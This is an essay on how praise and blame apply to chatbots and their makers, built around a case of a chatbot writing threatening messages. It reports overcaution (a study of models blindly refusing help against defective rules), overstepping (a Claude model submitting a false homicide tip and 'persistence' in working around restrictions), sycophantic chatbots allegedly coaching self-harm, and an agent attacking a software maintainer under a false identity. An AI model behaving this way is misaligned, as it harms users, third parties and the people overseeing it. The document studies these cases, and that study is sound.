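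Vilhauer (2015) argues in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible* that even if praise and blame have the same conditions, blame needs better evidence. Seriously harmful blame is justified only if nobody can reasonably doubt that the person acted freely. Harmless praise is justified if there is a reasonable possibility that they did. Similarly, he argues, a mere possibility of rain is reason enough to take an umbrella, but not to stop helping a village that needs a well.

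Vilhauer's argument rests on the difference between harm and benefit, and he says it implies no asymmetry where blame doesn't harm and praise doesn't benefit. If a chatbot feels nothing, calling it callous doesn't harm it and calling it kind doesn't benefit it, so the argument doesn't justify crediting it while doubting that anyone can blame it. Praise can also hurt other people, for instance by leading them to rely on a kindness that the chatbot doesn't have.

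### Why praise might ask for more

Stout starts from the common idea that people are praiseworthy when they intentionally do the right thing for the right reasons. That makes a good act harder to interpret than a bad one. If someone knowingly frightens a woman to please a friend, he gives her fear too little weight, whatever else he is thinking. If he refuses, he may care about her or be afraid of the police. Similarly, Altehenger and colleagues' healthcare robot shows good will only because it wants to relieve suffering for its own sake.

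Andrew Eshleman's *Worthy of Praise* (2014) places praise under attributability. After examining gratitude and esteem, he concludes that praiseworthiness isn't the positive counterpart of blameworthiness in the accountability sense. If he is right, a chatbot could deserve credit for a refusal even if we doubt that it can understand an angry person's demands. But the credit would depend on whether the refusal expressed something the chatbot cares about.

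Even the right motive doesn't always earn praise. Stout imagines that, after a tiring day, he keeps a promise to meet a friend for drinks because he made the promise and values the friendship. Nobody would praise him for that, but people would praise someone who wades into a pond to save a drowning boy, even though that is also a duty. Stout suggests that praise depends partly on what we can reasonably expect. For example, a young child who shares her toys unprompted deserves praise, while an adult who shares usually doesn't.

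The child who shares a toy is a useful precedent, because people praise her while exempting her from much blame. But adults praise children partly to teach them, and praising an AI system for that reason would be close to giving it a training reward. We can also expect less of an agent and still care about its motive. The child was generous only if she shared because the other child wanted the toy, not because her mother was watching.

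Praise may also require competence. In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility*, Madigan discusses Pierre in *War and Peace*, who orders reforms to make life easier for the peasants on his estates but, through his own clumsiness, makes it harder. Madigan thinks he deserves pity more than admiration, though his good will deserves some credit. A chatbot could be similarly clumsy if it refused to write threats but offered the man a polite letter listing everything the woman stands to lose in court.

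### Blind refusal

Safety training makes models refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. One question used to test for this is "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) study a different failure. They use "blind refusal" to mean a model's tendency to refuse help with breaking a rule without regard to whether the rule is defensible. The model understands that the user wants to break a rule, but it wrongly treats every rule as equally deserving of obedience.

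Pattison and colleagues generated 1,290 requests for help in getting around a rule. In most, the rule had a clear defect. Either the authority behind it was illegitimate, its content was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason to break it. In one example, an authoritarian government censors a journalist. The control cases involved rules that deserved compliance. Pattison and colleagues sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and another model classified the answers.

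The models gave usable help in 24.6 per cent of the cases with defective rules and 4.2 per cent of the control cases, so they responded to the difference, but not much. If a request is equally likely to involve a good rule or a defective one, learning that an average model in this study declined to help raises the probability that the rule was good from 50 to only about 56 per cent.

Some of these refusals may be reasonable. A chatbot can't check a stranger's story, and the study's cases assume that the user is telling the truth. Some requests also called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm. But when Pattison and colleagues excluded those requests, the models still declined to help in 59.6 per cent of the cases with defective rules.

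In 57.5 per cent of the cases with defective rules, the models discussed whether the defect undermined the rule, and more than half of the responses that declined to help included such a discussion. The true figures are probably lower, because the model that classified the responses found this kind of reasoning more often than human reviewers did. As with Mythos 5 during its attack, a model can discuss the right considerations without acting because of them. So a refusal that comes with a good moral explanation may have had some other cause.

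In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Lazar distinguishes recognising and understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. He thinks blind refusal comes from how developers train models after the initial stage, not from any limit on what the models can do.

The differences between models show why refusal rate is a poor measure of merit. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped in at most 10.8 per cent of the cases with defective rules. Grok 4 helped in 58.0 per cent, but also in 33.5 per cent of the control cases. Lazar calls both undiscriminating. That is a little harsh on Grok 4, because the gap of 24.5 percentage points between its two rates is slightly wider than average. But a model that helps people evade good rules in a third of cases hardly deserves credit for its judgement. Lazar thinks Gemini and Claude were better calibrated.

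### Why did the chatbot refuse?

The chatbot's refusal in the variant has at least three possible explanations. Words such as "scare" and "court" may have triggered the refusal. The chatbot may have applied a rule against intimidating people who go to court, without considering what the rule protects. Or it may have treated the woman's fear as a reason not to write the messages.

Fleig-Goldstein's test, in which the man rewords his request, shows whether a refusal survives pressure. To find out what the refusal responds to, the company should also check whether it disappears when the harm does. These three requests would separate the explanations:

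| Request | If wording caused the refusal | If a rule caused it | If her fear caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man wants frightening messages about a court case for a play | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| The man wants a "kind" note to the woman that mentions her new address and the trial | Helps | Refuses, if it sees that the rule applies | Refuses |
| The woman wants to change her locks, against the terms of her lease, because the man still has a key | Helps | Refuses | Helps |

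The company would have to make each request many times, and it could raise the stakes in steps. Lazar describes an experiment that does this with models' stated preferences. He and his co-authors wrote "ladders" of seven statements, each a little more worth choosing than the last, and compared every rung with the same set of alternatives. A model with coherent preferences should choose higher rungs more often. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent for coherence, compared with 10 per cent for a model without the later stages of training.

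The requests could range from a message that would mildly embarrass the woman to one that would make her fear for her life. If refusals became steadily more common as the threat grew, while the wording of the requests stayed equally mild, the most likely cause would be the severity of the harm. Researchers could compare this pattern with the harm signals they find inside models. They would also have to keep the model from recognising that it was being tested.

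If the chatbot only reacted to words, the refusal was lucky and earns no credit. If it applied a rule blindly, people can rely on it in similar cases, but they have no reason to call it considerate. Gogoshin would be less demanding because she ties responsibility to reliable behaviour. But her approach would give the same credit to a chatbot that protected the woman for her own sake and to one that would also refuse to help her change the locks.

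### Experiments on credit

Ordinary people already give machines credit, sometimes more readily than blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, had 746 people each read a story about a driver at a junction in poor visibility as another car approached with right of way. The driver's AI assistant was either on or off, and gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver either crashed or avoided the crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were by marking their agreement with statements on a scale from −100 to 100.

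When the assistant was on, its average rating was 86 points higher if the driver avoided the crash than if he crashed. Cohen's *d*, which divides a difference by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.64, and psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The driver's rating hardly changed with the outcome (3 points, *d* = 0.05). Turning the assistant on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points when he crashed and 43 points when he avoided it. Participants gave these ratings even though they described the assistant as a tool.

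In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device. Whether the device was on or off made no significant difference to anyone's responsibility. But the follow-up included only crashes, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary device would also get credit when a crash is avoided.

Longin and colleagues suggest that people apply a stricter standard of agency when something goes wrong, or see advisers as having more control over good outcomes than bad ones. A simpler explanation may be that the outcome depended on what the driver did with the assistant's advice. A sound warning helps to prevent a crash but doesn't help to cause one that happens anyway. If participants read the stories this way, the difference in their ratings was reasonable.

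*The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments in which judgments of a robot's responsibility varied with how the stories described it. When the stories described a robot in terms of mental states, participants held it more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones. When the researchers removed those descriptions and clarified the question about moral responsibility, the asymmetry reversed. Participants saw more intention in actions with good consequences and gave more praise for them, whether the agent was a robot or a human. The researchers suggest that people default to charitable explanations when a story doesn't mention a culpable state of mind. Because the wording of the question also changed, removing the descriptions may not explain the whole reversal.

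Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked about the human user instead of the AI system. In their stories, Robin publishes a blog post after skimming it. The post contains either helpful information or harmful disinformation. Robin wrote it by hand, with a standard language model, or with a "personalised" model trained on Robin's earlier writing. The 1,802 participants, in four countries, rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

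| Country (participants) | Credit lost by using a standard model instead of none | Credit gained by using a personalised model instead of a standard one | Change in blame from using a personalised model instead of a standard one |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (448) | 18.5 (*d* = 0.74) | 14.3 (0.58) | +1.8 (0.11), not significant |
| United States (463) | 24.7 (0.96) | 17.6 (0.68) | −2.7 (0.16), not significant |
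| China (603) | 11.8 (0.59) | 5.1 (0.26), not significant | +5.3 (0.34) |
| Singapore (288) | No usable data | 17.6 (0.68) | +3.7 (0.18), not significant |

Using a standard model reduced Robin's credit, and personalisation restored much of it outside China. Personalisation made little difference to blame, and the Chinese result was no longer statistically significant when Earp and colleagues adjusted for participants' attitudes to technology and experience with language models. British participants blamed Robin 11 to 13 points more for using either kind of model than for writing by hand. In every condition Robin got more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one, though Earp and colleagues warn that the two scales may not be comparable.

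These results conflict less than they seem to. Longin and colleagues found that people held a machine more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, while Earp and colleagues found that people gave a person more blame than credit. Both results fit the idea that credit for good work moves to the machine that did it. The robot study suggests that people blame a machine more than they credit it when the story gives it a mind, and readers have little reason to imagine a mind in a driving assistant that only issues warnings.

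The studies disagree about whether using AI reduces the human's share of the blame when things go wrong. The driver's rating fell, but Robin's blame didn't fall significantly in any country with a comparison group. This is probably because the stories differ. Robin published a post after barely reading it, which is careless however Robin produced it, while the driver was trying to cross a dangerous junction. Longin and colleagues' main scale also asked about "responsibility", which participants may have understood partly as causing the outcome.

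None of these experiments involved a refusal, and they don't show that machines deserve the credit they get. If people praise a robot more when the story doesn't describe its state of mind, their praise can't be a response to evidence of good motives, and may be closer to the praise people give a reliable car.

### Crediting the machine and blaming its maker

Someone might credit the chatbot for refusing but blame only the man and the company when it writes the threats. Whether this is a double standard depends on why they don't blame the chatbot.

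If a chatbot isn't to blame for complying because it has no concerns of its own, as Keshet argues, then its refusal doesn't express any concern either, and any credit belongs to the people who trained it. If it isn't to blame because it couldn't have done otherwise, Wolf's view makes it consistent to praise the chatbot for refusing without blaming it for complying. But that is a weak excuse, because the same model may refuse in one response and comply in another.

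The position is more plausible if the reason is that a chatbot can't understand the demand that resentment involves, since gratitude involves no demand. Shoemaker places both under accountability, but an agent might deserve thanks without being able to understand a reproach. If the chatbot refused because it gave weight to the woman's fear, she could perhaps be grateful to it even though resenting it would have been a mistake.

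The chatbot is still open to disapproval, which, like admiration, concerns what an agent cares about. If refusing to write the threats can show that the woman's fear matters to the chatbot, then writing them can show that her fear matters too little to it.

The company can fairly get more blame for the threats than credit for the refusal, because preventing its product from threatening people is a basic duty, like keeping an ordinary promise. But if the chatbot's training explains the threats, it presumably explains the refusal too. Someone who credits the chatbot itself for the refusal can't then say that its training leaves it with no fault for the threats.

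## Where blame goes when an AI system has helped do harm

Anyone who hears about the threatening messages can blame the man, the company, the chatbot, or all of them. Several research teams have asked people to divide blame in similar invented cases. Police, state governments and bereaved families have also had to decide whom to complain to when a real AI system did something harmful.

### Who sets the goal and who chooses the means

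*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to harmful compliance. British and American participants read about a user, an AI system and thefts from hacked bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the system to make money by hacking the accounts, and it does. In another, the user asks only for money, and the system decides to hack. In a third, the system also chooses the goal of making money, having worked out that money would increase its influence. In a follow-up study, an AI system gave the instruction and a person carried it out. Each study had about 160 participants, who each read one version and rated both parties from 0 to 100 on blame and other measures.

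| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| User tells the system to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the system chooses to hack | 50 | 74 |
| System chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| System tells a person to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| System asks a person for money, and the person chooses to hack | 94 | 25 |

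The man in the threatening-messages case chose both the goal and the means, since he asked for messages that would scare the woman into dropping her complaint. If these ratings apply to this case, most people would blame both him and the chatbot, but they would blame him far more.

People also seem to excuse an AI system for following orders when they wouldn't excuse a person. Participants gave a rating of 87 to a person who hacked bank accounts on instruction and 47 to a system that did the same. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the system as under the user's control, whereas a person could have said no. That is a poor reason to excuse a chatbot that refuses the same request in a variant of the case. But participants may also have doubted that the system could understand being reproached, which would be a better reason.

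The ratings can't separate these possibilities, because a "blame" score from 0 to 100 might reflect cool disapproval, which belongs to attributability, or anger, which belongs to accountability. Participants also rated how far each party had caused the thefts, which measures none of the three senses. They did treat the two questions differently, giving the system that hacked on instruction 62 for causing the loss, 15 points more than for blame.

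The results also cannot show that an AI system deserves any of this blame. The stories describe the system as deciding, inferring and seeking power, and participants had to take this as given. Philosophers dispute whether real systems do these things in the sense that matters for blame.

### What the agent knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked 513 people in the United States about Jarvis, who used a fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was a farm employee, a company or a robot that makes its own decisions. He either knew about the pollution or didn't. In some versions many people fell ill, and in others nobody did because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

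Knowledge affected blame much more than the kind of agent did. It accounted for about 22 per cent of the variance in blame that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 4 per cent for whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. So ignorance excuses a robot much as it excuses a person, as one would expect if people are responding to something like quality of will. Participants were also about as willing to say that the robot "knew" as to say it of the person or the company, even when they could have chosen the weaker claim that it "had information".

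The company got about as much blame as the employee. The robot got less than either when people fell ill. More surprisingly, a robot that knowingly made people ill got less blame than one whose pollution the rain had washed away. That difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047), so it needs a repeat. Stuart and Kneer suspect that once somebody is hurt, readers look for a human who is really responsible instead of focusing on the robot. If they are right, serious harm makes people less inclined to use a machine as a scapegoat. They also worry that a robot trained on people's blame could learn that it is blamed more for a near miss than for a disaster.

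This study comes a little closer to addressing attributability than Carro and Lagnado's, because participants rated what Jarvis knew and wanted as well as how much blame he deserved. But they learned what Jarvis knew from a sentence in the story. The study shows that people would blame a robot with such knowledge, but it doesn't show whether any robot has it.

### When blaming one party lowers blame for another

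People who fear that AI systems will become scapegoats expect that blaming the machine more will mean blaming others less, and some evidence supports them. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants about a human and a machine acting independently in settings such as driving, medicine and war. People blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, blaming one more went with blaming the other less. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo, in which people who saw a mind in an AI system blamed it more and held the human less accountable.

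But a fall in someone's blame is sometimes justified. The user in the bank story rightly gets less blame when he only asks for money (50) than when he orders the hacking (87), because asking for money is a much smaller wrong. To show that blame has shifted unfairly, researchers have to keep his conduct the same and change something else.

Carro and Lagnado did this in another study by describing the AI system as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts. The user who had only asked for money now received a blame rating of 28 instead of 50 for the same behavior. The user who had ordered the hacking received 93, no lower than before. A further study added a developer who had either released the system knowing that it could attack banks or never tested it. Blame for the user fell again, more clearly for the one who had only asked for money, even though the story also said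 that the user had left the system unsupervised. Ratings of the AI system barely changed.

So careless people lose blame more easily than people who intended the harm. That matters for companies, because critics most often accuse them of carelessness. It is slightly reassuring that the developer got about the same blame in both versions, although the AI system's blame differed. But the developer's conduct differed too, so this is a weak test of whether blaming a machine protects its maker.

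Other evidence points the opposite way. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), about 1,800 people across four studies read about a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake with bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't show which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility out of 100 when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a second person, even when they imagined being that human themselves.

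These findings may fit together, because Meier and colleagues' machines act on their own, while the loan system works within a job that people designed. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy, meaning how free the AI system seemed to decide for itself, mediated the effect. If that explains why the findings differ, a company that advertises its chatbot as an independent agent makes the chatbot easier to blame.

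Neither study separates the different senses of responsibility. Meier and colleagues asked about blame and causation, and "responsibility" in the loan studies could mean being at fault or having to answer for what the team did. The loan studies also show why such ratings aren't evidence that someone deserves blame, since participants gave the human extra responsibility without learning anything about what he had done.

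### Judging every AI system by one

Disapproval of an AI system that did wrong can also spread to AI systems that didn't. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, told participants about an office assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the second of their two experiments, with 684 people, the assistant, Ezal, was either a human or an AI system. In a control version, Ezal downloaded ordinary software.

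Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely AI systems or humans in general are to act immorally. After reading about the malicious AI system, people rated AI systems 3.61, compared with 2.51 in the control version. After reading about the malicious human, they rated humans 4.15, compared with 4.05 in the control version, which is no real difference. The first experiment, with 720 people, compared chatbot assistants with human assistants, and the bad impression spread in both cases. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AI systems as all much alike, as they often do with groups they don't belong to.

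Of these measures, this one is closest to attributability, because it concerns what an agent is disposed to do. But a judgement of character is fair only if it rests on the agent's own conduct, and in the UK institute's tests even two versions of the same company's model behaved very differently. If the woman in the threatening-messages case concludes that every chatbot is servile, she may be wise to be careful with them, but that gives her no grounds to criticise a chatbot that would have refused.

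### The false tip in Philadelphia

Real complaints show what people want from each party as well as how much they blame it. In July 2026 Anthropic asked one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

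The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police. They learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement.

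All of these demands were directed at the company. The police called the tip false, which is a judgement about what the model wrote, but they didn't ask the model to explain itself and showed no sign of resenting it. They spoke of it as a system that its makers should have kept under control, which is Strawson's objective attitude. The complaint about the delay couldn't have applied to the model, because noticing the tip and reporting it was Anthropic's job.

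Anthropic judged the model in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), where it listed cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form "when it should not have". It described most of the conduct it reported as "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and said it was changing its training to reduce further "misbehavior". "Persistence" names a tendency, so applying it to Claude is a mild attributability judgement. But the word fits the false tip badly, because the instructions left the model free to submit the form. A single run in which the model was told to perform example tasks is also weak evidence of how it regards grieving families.

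In this case people set an open-ended task and the model chose the means. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI system more than the user in cases like this, but the police still went to the company. The two responses are consistent because the participants were rating fault, while the police wanted somebody to warn them sooner and stop it from happening again.

### Eight states against OpenAI

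On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. They also allege that the chatbot can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourage people to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose penalties and damages.

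In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, criticized both the company and the chatbot. She accused OpenAI of hurting children and lying to Iowans, then said that ChatGPT was coaching people to commit suicide "all while pretending to be their fake friend". Here she judged the chatbot as one might judge a treacherous person. But she demanded nothing from it, and only OpenAI is a defendant.

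Carro and Lagnado mention two American teenagers who died by suicide in 2024 and 2025 after becoming dependent on chatbots, one made by Character.AI and the other by OpenAI. The teenagers' families blame the chatbots and have sued the companies.

OpenAI replied that it had built strong protections for young users, that no system can be perfect, and that states should make policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It did not blame the chatbot in that reply. Doing so would have been a strange defence, because the suits rest on consumer protection law, under which it doesn't matter whether ChatGPT has a will of its own. The states also allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable. If they are right, worse behaviour by ChatGPT strengthens their case against OpenAI.

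### Harm done on instruction

Developers also have to decide how far a user's request excuses an AI system's part in harm. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models holds what Claude does unprompted to a higher standard than what it does on request. It also treats harm that Claude does directly as generally worse than harm that a third party freely does with Claude's help. Anthropic draws the same distinctions between people. A financial adviser who puts a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions, and a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who taught a lockpicking class to someone who later broke in. Anthropic adds that all four may have done something wrong.

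This agrees with Carro and Lagnado's participants, who blamed the AI system less when the user had ordered the hacking (47) than when it had thought of hacking by itself (74). By the same standard, the false tip in Philadelphia was the more serious kind of act, because nobody asked for it and the model submitted it directly. The model wrote the threatening messages on request, and they frightened the woman only because the man sent them. The messages still did far more harm than the tip, and the constitution counts the severity of harm separately.

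The two comparisons fit the threatening-messages case less well than they seem to. The client who asks for bad investments is risking his own money, so his instruction is partly consent, but the woman consented to nothing. The locksmith teaches a general skill without knowing what any student is planning, whereas the chatbot's reasoning included what the messages were for. Without consent or ignorance, there is much less reason to treat an instructed harm as a lesser one. The man's request increases his own guilt but does little to reduce the chatbot's.

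A developer that holds its model to a lower standard for harm it is told to do helps determine how often the model complies. The developer has to answer for that choice, whether or not people also blame the model.

### Does blaming the chatbot let anyone off?

*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses Davies's term "accountability sink" for a system, such as a dense bureaucracy or an opaque algorithm, whose structure absorbs blame so that nobody has to answer for the harm. A chatbot could work this way. Suppose the woman complains, and the company's spokesman agrees that the chatbot behaved terribly. Whether she loses anything by this depends on the sense in which he is blaming the chatbot.

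If he means that the chatbot was servile, he may be right, but the company owes her no less, because it trained the chatbot to please its users. An employer who rewards his staff for never saying no can't excuse himself by saying they are obliging. Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that companies are morally responsible for harm from chatbots even though they can't perfectly control what the chatbots write, because they keep some control after release and can monitor how people use the chatbots. So the woman strengthens her complaint when she describes what is wrong with the chatbot.

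The company might reply that nobody could have foreseen the fault. If that is true, the company is less to blame because it could not have known about the fault, and this would be so even if the chatbot had no character. On Kiener's view, the company might still owe her an explanation.

Answerability is different because one party's answer can take the place of another's. If the company forwards the chatbot's story about a painful trial and closes the case, the woman never hears what tests the company ran or why it released the chatbot when it did. The chatbot can't tell her these things, since even an accurate account of its own reasons wouldn't explain the company's decisions.

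Accountability allows a similar substitution. The company could announce that it had withdrawn the chatbot, as if it had dismissed a bad employee, and the public might feel that someone had been punished for the harm. But the chatbot can't compensate the woman or help her revive her complaint. Although a person can resent two wrongdoers without resenting either less, public attention and a court's time are limited, so a company gains if people spend them on its product instead of on its own conduct.

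The man might say that the chatbot wrote the threats, but Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that this wouldn't help him much, since a user who orders the harmful means gets nearly all the blame, however the researchers describe the machine. If he had asked only for help in getting the complaint dropped and the chatbot had come up with the threats, people would probably blame him less and the chatbot more, as they did when the AI system chose to hack. But the system in the bank story carried out the theft itself, whereas the man would still have read the threats and decided to send them, making them his own.

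Blaming a machine is most likely to mislead people when they can't see anyone else involved. Nguyen and colleagues discuss an AI agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source system, which attacked the maintainer of a software project after he rejected its code. The agent used an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it. Blaming the agent did not reduce that person's obligations to the maintainer, but anyone satisfied with blaming it had less reason to keep looking for the person responsible.

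People can hold several parties responsible at once. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked 34 participants who was responsible for manipulative replies from chatbots. The participants named companies, the models and users, and often described the responsibility as shared. The woman can likewise tell the company that its chatbot was servile and that the man was cruel, and still ask the company to explain why its chatbot writes threats on request and to help her get back to court.
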